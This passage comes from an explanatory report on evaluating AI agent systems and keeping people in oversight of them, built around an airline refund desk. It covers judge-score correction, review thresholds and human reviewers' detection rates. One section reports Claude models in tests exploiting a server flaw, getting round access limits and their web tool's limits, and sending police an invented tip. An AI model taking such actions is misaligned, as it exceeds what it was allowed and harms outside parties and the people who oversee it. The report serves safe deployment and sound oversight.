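The 32 false passes raise the judge's rate and the 8 false failures lower it. The net error is (32 − 8)/400, or 6 points, so the corrected rate is 88% − 6% = 82%. The desk therefore handled about 8,200 requests well, compared with 8,800 under the uncorrected rate.

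The margin of error has two parts, one from the 400 labels and one from the 10,000 verdicts. The difference f − y is 1 in 32 cases, −1 in 8 and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 40/400 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.0964/400 + 0.1056/10,000) = 3.1 points

The human labels alone would also give an estimate of 82%, but with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/400), or 3.8 points. People would have to label about 590 cases to reach 3.1 points without the judge.

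The two estimates match here only because the judge passed 88% of both the sample and all cases. Suppose the sample had, by chance, contained harder cases, and the judge had passed 340 of them and people had passed 316. The human labels alone would give 79%. The corrected rate would still be 88% − 6% = 82%, because the judge's lower pass rate in the sample shows that these cases were harder than average.

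A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If judge and people disagreed on 20% of cases instead of 10%, with the same net error, the margin would be 4.4 points, wider than with the human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, adjusts how much the predictions count, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. For a pass rate, this amounts to multiplying f by a weight λ in both terms:

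corrected rate = λ × (average of f over all N cases) + average of (y − λf) over the n labelled cases

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the best λ is about 0.71, which lowers the margin to 3.0 points.

The judge in this example agrees with people 90% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61), but it passes 32 of the 72 cases that people fail. It passes 320 of the 328 cases that people pass, so its net detection rate for good cases is 320/328 − 32/72, or 0.53.

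The 6-point correction applies only to this month's cases. If the judge's pass rate falls to 84% next month, subtracting 6 points again would give 78%. But if the judge still passes the same shares of good and bad cases, Luo and Gao's formula gives a true rate of (0.84 − 0.444)/0.531, or 74.5%. This estimate is lower because a month with more bad cases also has more false passes. Labeling a fresh sample avoids assuming that either the correction or the error rates stayed the same.

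### What breaks the correction

**Non-random samples.** Having people label only the cases that look interesting can bias the correction. Suppose they label 400 cases that the judge failed and find that one in six should have passed. This sample contains no false passes, so the formula would add 16.7 points and give a corrected rate of 105%. To label more of the cases the judge failed than of those it passed, the evaluator can sample at random within each group and weight each group by its share of all cases. Several runs of the same request also provide less evidence than the same number of different requests.

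**Labels that depend on the judge.** If reviewers see the judge's verdict first, some of them will defer to it. If they defer in half of the 40 disagreements, the labels will show only 16 false passes and 4 false failures. The corrected rate then becomes 85%, with a margin of only 2.3 points. This result looks more precise but is wrong, and its range no longer includes the 82% that independent labels gave. Reviewers should therefore label the cases without seeing the judge's verdicts.

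The correction formula moves the judge's score towards the reviewers' labels, even when those labels are inconsistent. If half the reviewers count a handover as a success and the others count it as a failure, the result depends partly on who labelled which case. More labels would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't remove this dependence.

Tuning a judge on the same labelled cases used to correct its score can hide its errors on other cases. Suppose a developer keeps rewriting the judge's prompt until 20 of the 32 false passes in the sample disappear, but the judge makes as many errors as before on other cases. The formula then gives a net error of 1 point and a corrected score of 87%. The airline needs one set of labelled cases for improving the judge and another, which the developer never sees, for correcting its score.

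The correction is also of limited use for rare events. If one request in 200 ends in a wrong payment, a sample of 400 requests will contain about two. Code that checks every payment is a better choice for such errors.

### When the experts disagree

Experts may disagree because one made a mistake, they saw different records, the guideline is unclear, or the case allows more than one view. Each expert should label the case independently and note the reason before the group discusses it, since otherwise the most confident expert may decide the label. If the experts saw different records, the evaluator gives them the same ones and asks them to label the case again.

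If a labeling guideline is unclear, the evaluator should rewrite it and have every affected case labeled again. In one telecom condition studied by Singh and colleagues, three annotators counted how many turns an agent took to recover from an error, and their averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0. They probably disagreed about where a recovery begins and ends, and correcting the automated judge can't fix that. When annotators disagreed strongly about a conversation, Singh and colleagues had a fourth, senior annotator decide instead of taking a majority vote. Evaluators who do this should also keep the original labels, because they show how uncertain the final label is.

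High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their labels are right. Luo and Gao point out that reviewers who rarely report a problem will agree with each other most of the time. When they start to look more carefully, their agreement may fall while their labels improve.

Some disagreements will remain, for example about whether a short reply to an upset passenger was acceptable. The evaluator can calculate the score under each view. Suppose the experts were split on 28 of the 400 cases, and the senior expert passed 16 of these and failed 12. The corrected pass rate is 78% if all 28 count as failures and 85% if they all count as passes. The airline should report this range alongside the 82%. It should also decide which standard it wants, since labelling more cases won't settle that.

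## Deciding which cases a person must review

A corrected pass rate describes the whole month, so the airline can't use it to decide which refunds to stop before paying them. Some refunds are worth stopping because they are critical operations, meaning actions whose errors would be costly, dangerous or hard to undo. A review gate is a point where work stops until a person decides.

Before the airline launches the desk, someone has to decide whether the test evidence justifies giving the agents more power. Individual cases also need decisions once the desk is live, and there are too many for people to read them all.

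### From simulation to full use

A test pipeline for the refund desk could look like this, with invented requirements:

| Stage | What the agents can affect | Evidence that opens the next gate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented passengers and a test ledger | No wrong payment in 3,000 different requests, and correct handling of planned faults |
| Replay of past cases | Copies of last year's requests | No more errors than the staff made on the same cases, with an explanation for every disagreement |
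| Running alongside staff | Nothing, because the agents only propose and the staff decide | Similar results on current requests, and a review workload that the staff can handle |
| Limited live use | 5% of requests and refunds of up to €100, with a person approving each payment | Two months in which reviewers stop no more payments than the earlier stages predicted |
| Full use | All requests, within the payment limits for the group | None, but written conditions send the desk back a stage |

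In a simulation, the evaluator can stage rare and dangerous cases, but the passengers behave only as the evaluator imagines. Past cases are real, but the records contain only what happened at the time, so an agent gets no answer if it asks a question that the staff never asked. The staff also made mistakes, so when the agents disagree with them, the agents aren't always wrong.

Running the agents alongside the staff shows how they handle current requests. The staff should decide each case before seeing the agents' proposal, since otherwise their agreement means little. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why this stage is worthwhile. Researchers first ran Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it at 12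 sites on 9,266 current cases without letting it affect anyone's care. The current data differed enough from the past data that the system needed a new threshold, which the test on past cases had not revealed.

Limited live use provides little evidence about rare errors. Five percent of the desk's traffic is 500 requests a month. If none of them leads to a wrong payment, the upper bound on the rate of wrong payments is still about 0.6%, which could mean 60 a month at full volume. At this stage, the €100 limit therefore protects the airline more than a clean record does.

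The evaluator should write down the requirements before each stage begins, and the person who approves the move to the next stage should not have a deadline that depends on that approval. After a change of model or a rewritten prompt, the desk must return to the replay stage or an earlier one.

### Limits for the test environment

A test agent with access to the real world can affect it even in the early stages, which are supposed to be harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of such actions by Claude models. They used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government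 agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used a tip form to send the police an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out form submissions. The tip went to spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

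Listing what the agents may reach and having the network block everything else is safer than listing forbidden actions, because agents could still take any harmful action the writer forgot to list. For the refund desk, the allowed systems are the test booking system, the test ledger and a test mailbox.

The evaluator also has to check that the limits work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the environment to the open internet. Before a test, the evaluator can send a harmless request from the environment to an outside address and confirm that it fails.

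Testers sometimes leave the connection open on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. This was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Searching transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for blocking the action. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents caused by the configuration mistake, which it disclosed in July. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

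Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more direct protection, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the police tip, since that model had permission to use the web. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had already turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations when it published the October report, and will keep it off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

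### Five rules for choosing cases

Once the desk is live, software has to pick the cases a person will see. Most systems combine several rules and send a case to a reviewer if any of them applies.

| Rule | On the refund desk | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| All critical operations | Every refund above €200, and every refund that cancels the rest of a trip | Frequent small errors |
| Low confidence | The fare-rules agent gives its ruling less than a 97% chance of being right | Confident mistakes |
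| Disagreement between graders | A code check passes the amount, but the model judge fails the explanation | Mistakes that all the graders share |
| Novelty | The request is unlike any that the desk has handled | Ordinary-looking requests with a wrong fact |
| Random share | 5% of the cases that no other rule picked | Most individual errors, because the share is small |

The rule for critical operations is the easiest to enforce, because ordinary software can read the amount. The limit should apply to the total refunded for a booking, since otherwise two refunds of €150 would get past it.

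An agent's confidence is less dependable. In the earlier trace where the intake agent wrote "neither flight used", the fare-rules agent had a clear note and a clear rule, so nothing in its input would have lowered its confidence. The request was also an ordinary schedule change, so the novelty rule would not have sent it to a person. A code check that compares the refund with the price of the unused flight would have found a mismatch.

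To measure novelty, software can turn each request into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and calculate the distance to the nearest past request. This won't detect changes that don't appear in the text of the requests. If the airline rewrites a fare rule overnight, tomorrow's requests will look just like yesterday's. The airline should therefore also treat a case as new when a rule, tool or model has changed since the last test.

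Checking only the cases that the first four rules select can't show how many wrong payments those rules miss. Suppose the rules select 2,000 of the month's 10,000 requests, and reviewers find 48 wrong payments among them. Those 48 might be nearly all of the month's wrong payments or only a small share. Complaints won't show how many others there are, because passengers who receive too much money seldom write in.

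A random 5% of the other 8,000 requests is 400 cases. If reviewers find two wrong payments in that sample, they would probably find about 40 by reviewing all 8,000. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, there are actually about 60 wrong payments among the selected cases and 50 among the rest, so the rules selected only about 60 of the 110 wrong payments.

Two errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for wrong payments the rules missed is about 6 to 180 a month. If the same error rate continued for a year, reviewers would find 24 errors in 4,800 random cases, and the range would narrow to between 32 and 74 a month.

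At €6 per review, the random share costs €2,400 a month and prevents two losses of at most €500, so the errors it stops don't cover its cost. The airline is paying for the measurement, so it should not drop the random cases first when reviewers are busy.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that a payment is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the airline pays c and still loses p(1 − d)L on average. The review is cheaper when

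c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which gives p > c/(dL)

If a review costs €6 and catches 80% of errors, and an error would lose €500, the review saves more than it costs on average when the probability of error is above 6/(0.8 × 500), or 1.5%. For a loss of €50, the threshold is 15%.

If about 1% of all payments are wrong, reviewing every case would cost more than it saves. It would cost €60,000 a month and prevent at most 80 losses of €500, or €40,000. The rules in the last example make review worthwhile because they select cases that are more likely to contain errors. Reviewing those 2,000 cases costs €12,000, and the 48 errors found there could have cost up to €24,000.

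The formula leaves out correct payments that a reviewer wrongly stops. If this happens to a share f of correct payments and each costs G, the threshold becomes

p > (c + fG)/(dL + fG)

In the earlier example, refusing a valid claim cost €260. With G at that value and f at 2%, the threshold rises from 1.5% to 2.8% for a €500 loss and from 15% to 25% for a €50 loss. All these thresholds assume that p is well calibrated.

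Reviewers' time may also run out before the worthwhile cases do. The 2,400 cases in the example, including the random share, take 200 hours at five minutes each. If the airline has only 100 hours, it should set aside time for the random share and rank the other cases by expected saving per minute:

pdL/t, where t is the review time in minutes

A 15-minute review of a case with a 3% chance of a €500 loss saves €12 on average, or €0.80 per minute. A five-minute review of a case with a 5% chance of a €200 loss saves only €8, but that is €1.60 per minute, so it should come first. The shortage of review time also raises the threshold for review. If all reviews take equally long and the least valuable one that fits saves €10, any other case has to save more than €10 to replace it. For a €500 loss, this raises the threshold from a 1.5% chance to 2.5%. The airline also has to decide what happens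 to a payment that nobody reviews in time, and holding it is safer than releasing it.

Expected cost is a poor guide to irreversible harm. Suppose an action could cause a loss of €1 million, and a review would catch 80% of errors. The review saves an average of €8 if the probability of the loss is 1 in 100,000, and €800 if it is 1 in 1,000. It is hard to establish by testing which probability is right, because ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent runs without a failure. Some losses also have no sensible price. If the desk mistakenly cancels the seat of a passenger travelling to a funeral and someone else buys it, compensation doesn't make up for missing the funeral.

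For such actions, a person should approve every case, however confident the agents are. Making the action reversible may be even better. If the airline holds a cancelled seat for 24 hours before reselling it, most mistakes become easy to correct, and the ordinary threshold applies again.

### A threshold with a guarantee

An evaluator can set the threshold from human labels instead of trusting a stated probability. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) did this in *Trust or Escalate* (ICLR 2025) for model judges that decide which of two texts people would prefer. A judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the case stays undecided. On the refund desk, an undecided case would go to a person.

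The judge's confidence comes from simulated annotators. The prompt shows the judge a few choices by one human annotator and asks for a verdict on the new case. The software repeats this with examples from other annotators, typically five in total, and averages the judge's probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. On a set of chatbot answers, when GPT-4 was asked to state its confidence as a number, it gave a higher number to a verdict people agreed with than to one they didn't 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With simulated annotators, the figure was 72%.

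In their main tests, Jung and colleagues used 500 cases with human labels to set the threshold. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it gradually. At each step, they counted how many cases the judge would decide and how often it disagreed with the human majority. From these counts, they calculated an upper bound for the true disagreement rate, and they stopped lowering the threshold before this bound exceeded the allowed rate.

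Suppose the airline allows 5% disagreement. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 of the labelled cases and gets five wrong. The measured rate is 2.5% and the 90% upper bound is about 4.6%, so this threshold is acceptable. With six wrong, the bound would be about 5.2%, and the airline would have to keep the previous, stricter threshold.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90%, the judge will agree with people on at least the target share of the new cases it decides. The 90% refers to the luck of the draw in choosing the labelled cases. Jung and colleagues checked it by splitting their data at random 1,000 times. These are the results for judging summaries, with a target of 90% agreement:

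| Method | Cases decided | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold based on the measured rate alone | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two methods decided nearly the same share of cases, but leaving out the margin for chance made the threshold fail about half the time. With the guarantee, 44% of cases remain undecided, which would be a lot for people to review. The judges were GPT-4 and two weaker models, so newer models could probably decide more. The undecided cases also tend to be hard for people. On a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on the undecided cases, compared with 90% on the others, so one reviewer's opinion may not settle them.

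The proof assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones are random draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues also tested the method with labelled answers from one group of chatbots and new answers from another, and the target was still met in more than 90% of trials. That change is fairly mild, and a new fare rule, or passengers who have learned which wording gets a refund, could cause the target to be missed more often. The airline can reset the threshold using fresh random samples.

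When applying the method to payments, the airline should set the limit on the share of wrong payments among those released without review, rather than on the judge's agreement with people. If 99% of payments are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 99% of the time but catches no wrong payments. For a limit of 0.1%, the airline would need about 2,300 labelled cases without an error, far more than 500.

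The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so some payments can carry a higher risk. Among 1,000 released payments, 900 might have an error probability of 0.5% and 100 a probability of 5%. The average is below 1%, but with €500 at stake, a person should have reviewed those 100.

### What the person is asked to do

A person can answer a question, correct a draft or approve an action, and these forms of help aren't interchangeable. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied human participation on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. It compared five models working alone with the same models working as equal partners with a person simulated by GPT-4.1.

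On average, the partnership raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing because it couldn't use the help. When the simulated person also volunteered information at a fixed point, GPT-4.1 solved 27 coding and research tasks that it had failed in the equal partnership, but failed 13 others that it had solved there. Wu and colleagues attribute those failures to input that came too early or was redundant or distracting.

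They also allowed only one kind of help at a time. Answering questions worked best when a fact or a requirement was missing at the start. Correcting drafts worked best when the work needed repeated checking. The difference was largest on tasks with a protected action, such as changing a booking, that required a person's permission:

| Help available to GPT-4.1 | Tasks without an unauthorised action |
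|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 51% |
| Corrections to drafts | 54% |
| Approval of actions | 100% |
| All three | 97% |

There were only 35 such tasks, so the difference between 97% and 100% is probably a single task. The large gap supports making approval a separate step that the payment tool enforces. A reviewer who chats with the agents and comments on their plan hasn't necessarily authorised anything. But the measure records only whether the agent had permission, not whether the person was right to give it.

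The simulated people also had unlimited time. GPT-4.1 played them and judged the results, which may have favoured it because it was also one of the models tested. Changing the simulated person's manner moved GPT-4.1's success rate by up to 22 points in coding and 63 in bargaining, so results with one type of reviewer are weak evidence about the others. The airline should run a similar experiment with its own staff.

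### Mammography as a tested hybrid

A Swedish trial tested the use of AI risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

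| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, with a 95% range from 35% fewer to 18% more. This shows that the new method was no more than 20% worse, which was the trial's limit, but not that it was better. Most of the gain in the first row comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since only 11 fewer were found later. Some of the additional cancers might not have caused symptoms within the two years of follow-up.

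The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to the trial's interim results, reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women.

The trial is good evidence that a routing rule can save work without lowering quality. Its follow-up served the same purpose as the random share on the refund desk. It identified cancers that everyone had missed at screening, which were needed to calculate the 80.5%.

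Still, the result doesn't justify letting agents act without review. A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and the AI system decided only whether a second radiologist should read it too. On the refund desk, the choice is usually between one reviewer and none. The system also answered one question about one set of images, whereas a refund case may contain dozens of actions, each changing what the next agent sees. Passengers can also word requests to look routine, whereas patients don't manipulate their mammograms to get a low score. Even within screening, the trial covered only one country, one type of mammography device, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

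An update can also change what a routing rule does. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in the trial with a newer one on Norwegian data. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For cancers found between screenings, the share was about 45% with both versions, so more than half of those cancers would have gone to a single reader. Agents change more often than medical devices, so the airline would have to check its thresholds after every update.

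### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

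Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, and it sets no review rate or error threshold. But when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

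An airline refund desk probably doesn't count as high-risk, but the same abilities are useful there. The review screen should show the booking as well as the agents' summary, so that the reviewer can notice if they contradict each other. The reviewer also needs a way to stop all copies of the desk at once, because a wrong note in one may already have reached the others.

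## Checking that human reviewers catch errors

A review gate prevents losses only if the reviewer notices wrong payments. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers on the refund desk catch 80% of errors and wrongly stop 2% of correct payments. The review log can't confirm either figure, because a missed error looks the same there as a correctly approved payment. The airline therefore has to test its reviewers as it tests its agents, using cases whose right answer it already knows.

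### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong cases that a reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases they stop. If a reviewer stops 70 of 100 wrong payments and 40 of 2,000 correct ones, the rates are 70% and 2%. The evaluator needs both rates because a reviewer who stops every case has a detection rate of 100%.

Reviewers' false-alarm rate can change while the share of errors they catch stays the same. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied how 360 specialists in England read mammograms from more than a million women. Between the first and the 200th case after a break, the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, but they found cancers at the same rate. The specialists were raising fewer false alarms, which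 someone who tracked only callbacks might have mistaken for growing carelessness.

### Planting known errors

Many airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Software inserts an image of a fictional gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener spots it and gives the screener feedback. At many airports subject to EU rules, screeners who find too few of these items must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at one airport found 88% of the planted items.

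Reviewers may catch fewer real errors than planted ones. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images with planted threats, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. Planting also makes threats more common, and people are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears. In an undercover operation that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention, screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a high score on planted errors doesn't guarantee a high score on real ones.

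For the refund desk, good planted errors would be real past mistakes with new names and dates. They should include omissions, such as a case summary that leaves out an earlier refund. The payment software has to block the payment if a reviewer approves a planted case.

The margin of error for a detection rate is calculated the same way as for a pass rate based on human labels. For a detection rate of 80%, the 95% margin is 11 percentage points with 50 planted errors, 8 with 100 and 5 with 250. The desk's reviewers see 2,400 cases a month, of which about 60 contain an error. Planting 50 more each month would cost €300 a month in review time and raise the share of cases with an error from about 2.6% to 4.6%. After three months, the airline would know the team's detection rate to within 6 points. If five reviewers shared the 150 planted cases equally, each person's rate would have a margin of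 14 points, which is too wide to rank them.

Reviewers should know that the airline plants errors, roughly how often, and what it does with the results, but not which cases are planted. They should learn the answer after each decision. The airline should also be honest about how often the agents are wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments with a fictional medical task in which warnings made participants less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up nine lines of a financial statement. It made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups when told that 3% of the entries were wrong instead of the true 30%. That result isn't direct evidence about people, but a falsely reassuring error rate is an obvious risk for them too.

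### When people and machines miss the same errors

Suppose 100 wrong payments go through automated checks, which miss 10. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors overall might be expected to miss three of those 10. But the errors that get past the checks may also be harder for people. If the reviewer catches only 40% of them, six remain:

100 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 6

The reviewer's overall catch rate can still be 70%, for example if the reviewer would catch 66 of the 90 errors that the checks find and 4 of the 10 that the checks miss. The overall rate is therefore the wrong one to use for the second check.

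A realistic catch rate for human reviewers is about 40%. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants knew that the automated checks covered only basic functions, and they fixed 28 of the 71 defects in the agent's code that these checks missed, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so it depends heavily on the kind of error.

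One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

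AI reviewers also overlap in what they miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would probably also increase when several systems' findings are combined.

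Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in model judges that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. Given a flawed note and an intact copy, the judges scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time if it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time if it left out a fact (chance is 50%). Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

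People may be more useful for catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. People and machines can therefore miss many of the same errors of one kind but few of the same errors of another.

To measure the overlap between automated checks and human review on the refund desk, the evaluator runs planted errors through the checks and gives reviewers the ones that get through. If reviewers catch 40% of 50 such errors, the margin of error is 14 percentage points. If the checks miss one error in ten, the evaluator needs to plant about 500 errors to get 50 for the reviewers.

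### Automation bias and workload

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias, omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer abandons a correct judgement because the machine's output contradicts it. For example, a reviewer makes a commission error if they correctly calculate a refund of €210 but approve €420 because the agents proposed it.

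Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary work.

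In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people judged X-ray images before and after seeing an AI system's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 for students). Automation bias makes a machine's errors harder to catch, but the machine's advice can still be useful. If this system were wrong in one case out of five, these readers would still gain about 10 points on average.

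The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. The airline should likewise expect more approvals if approving a refund takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation.

The evidence on workload is less clear. Reid and colleagues warn of "oversight saturation", where agents produce more work than people can review and people start approving repeated requests by reflex. But the mammogram readers detected as many cancers late in a session as early on, often after more than two hours. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a study in which baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes found as many planted threats as those who worked for 20. The mammogram readers set their own pace, and the screeners with longer sessions could choose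 to take a break. A refund reviewer with a growing queue may not be able to do either.

Two agents with almost the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. On the refund desk, that difference would mean 960 more reviews a month.

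### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agent design damages the abilities people need to oversee agents. Agents produce more text than a person can follow and keep asking for approval, so people start to approve without thinking. People also get less practice at the work the agents do, so they lose the knowledge they need to recognise mistakes. This leaves them least prepared for rare failures, when their oversight matters most.

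If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers who approve anything fluent may teach the agents to write confident, easily skimmed plans, which could lead reviewers to miss even more errors.

This position paper draws on other people's research. The evidence that people pay less attention to automated work is strong, but the evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill over time is still early and includes self-reports. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who used agents more often did no better or worse than others, although a single session couldn't reveal a slow loss of skill.

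One reply is that better interfaces, targeted review and automated checks can compensate. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and include such tools among their remedies, but they argue that an explanation helps only a reader who can still judge it, and that no interface fixes exhaustion or a lack of expertise. The evidence on interfaces, discussed below, mostly supports them. Targeted review did better in the Swedish mammography trial, though a radiologist still read every image. Automated checks help only with errors they can detect. The evidence shows that oversight can easily fail unnoticed, but not that it has to get worse.

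People can also learn from an agent's feedback. In *More than a Judge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 20 people test three apps and write reports, which an agent assessed. One group of ten increased their coverage of the required functions from 75% to 96% after revising their reports with the agent's feedback. On the next app, their first reports scored 87.5 for writing, compared with 79.0 for testers who had not yet received feedback, but their coverage was slightly lower, at 90% compared with 93%.

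The agent that gave the feedback also scored the results, so the testers may partly have learned what it scores highly. Wang and colleagues did not test whether people notice when the agent is wrong. They could have done so by planting false feedback, such as a claim that a tester's report missed a function it covered, and counting how many testers acted on it.

### Comparing the remedies

**Judging first.** Reviewers can record a decision before seeing the agents' proposal, so that the proposal can't influence their first judgement. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first judgement, the machine's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. This measures automation bias well, but there is less evidence that it prevents the bias, since the X-ray readers also judged first and some still switched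 to wrong answers. It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case. The airline could use it for the largest refunds and a random sample of others.

**Showing evidence instead of a summary.** *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to present an agent's finished web research to 12 people. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised the problem in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. When the answer was correct, they failed to accept it in 8% of cases with the flowchart, 17% with the summary and 0% with the list. The questions differed between displays, so this is only weak evidence that the list works best. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process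 looked reasonable.

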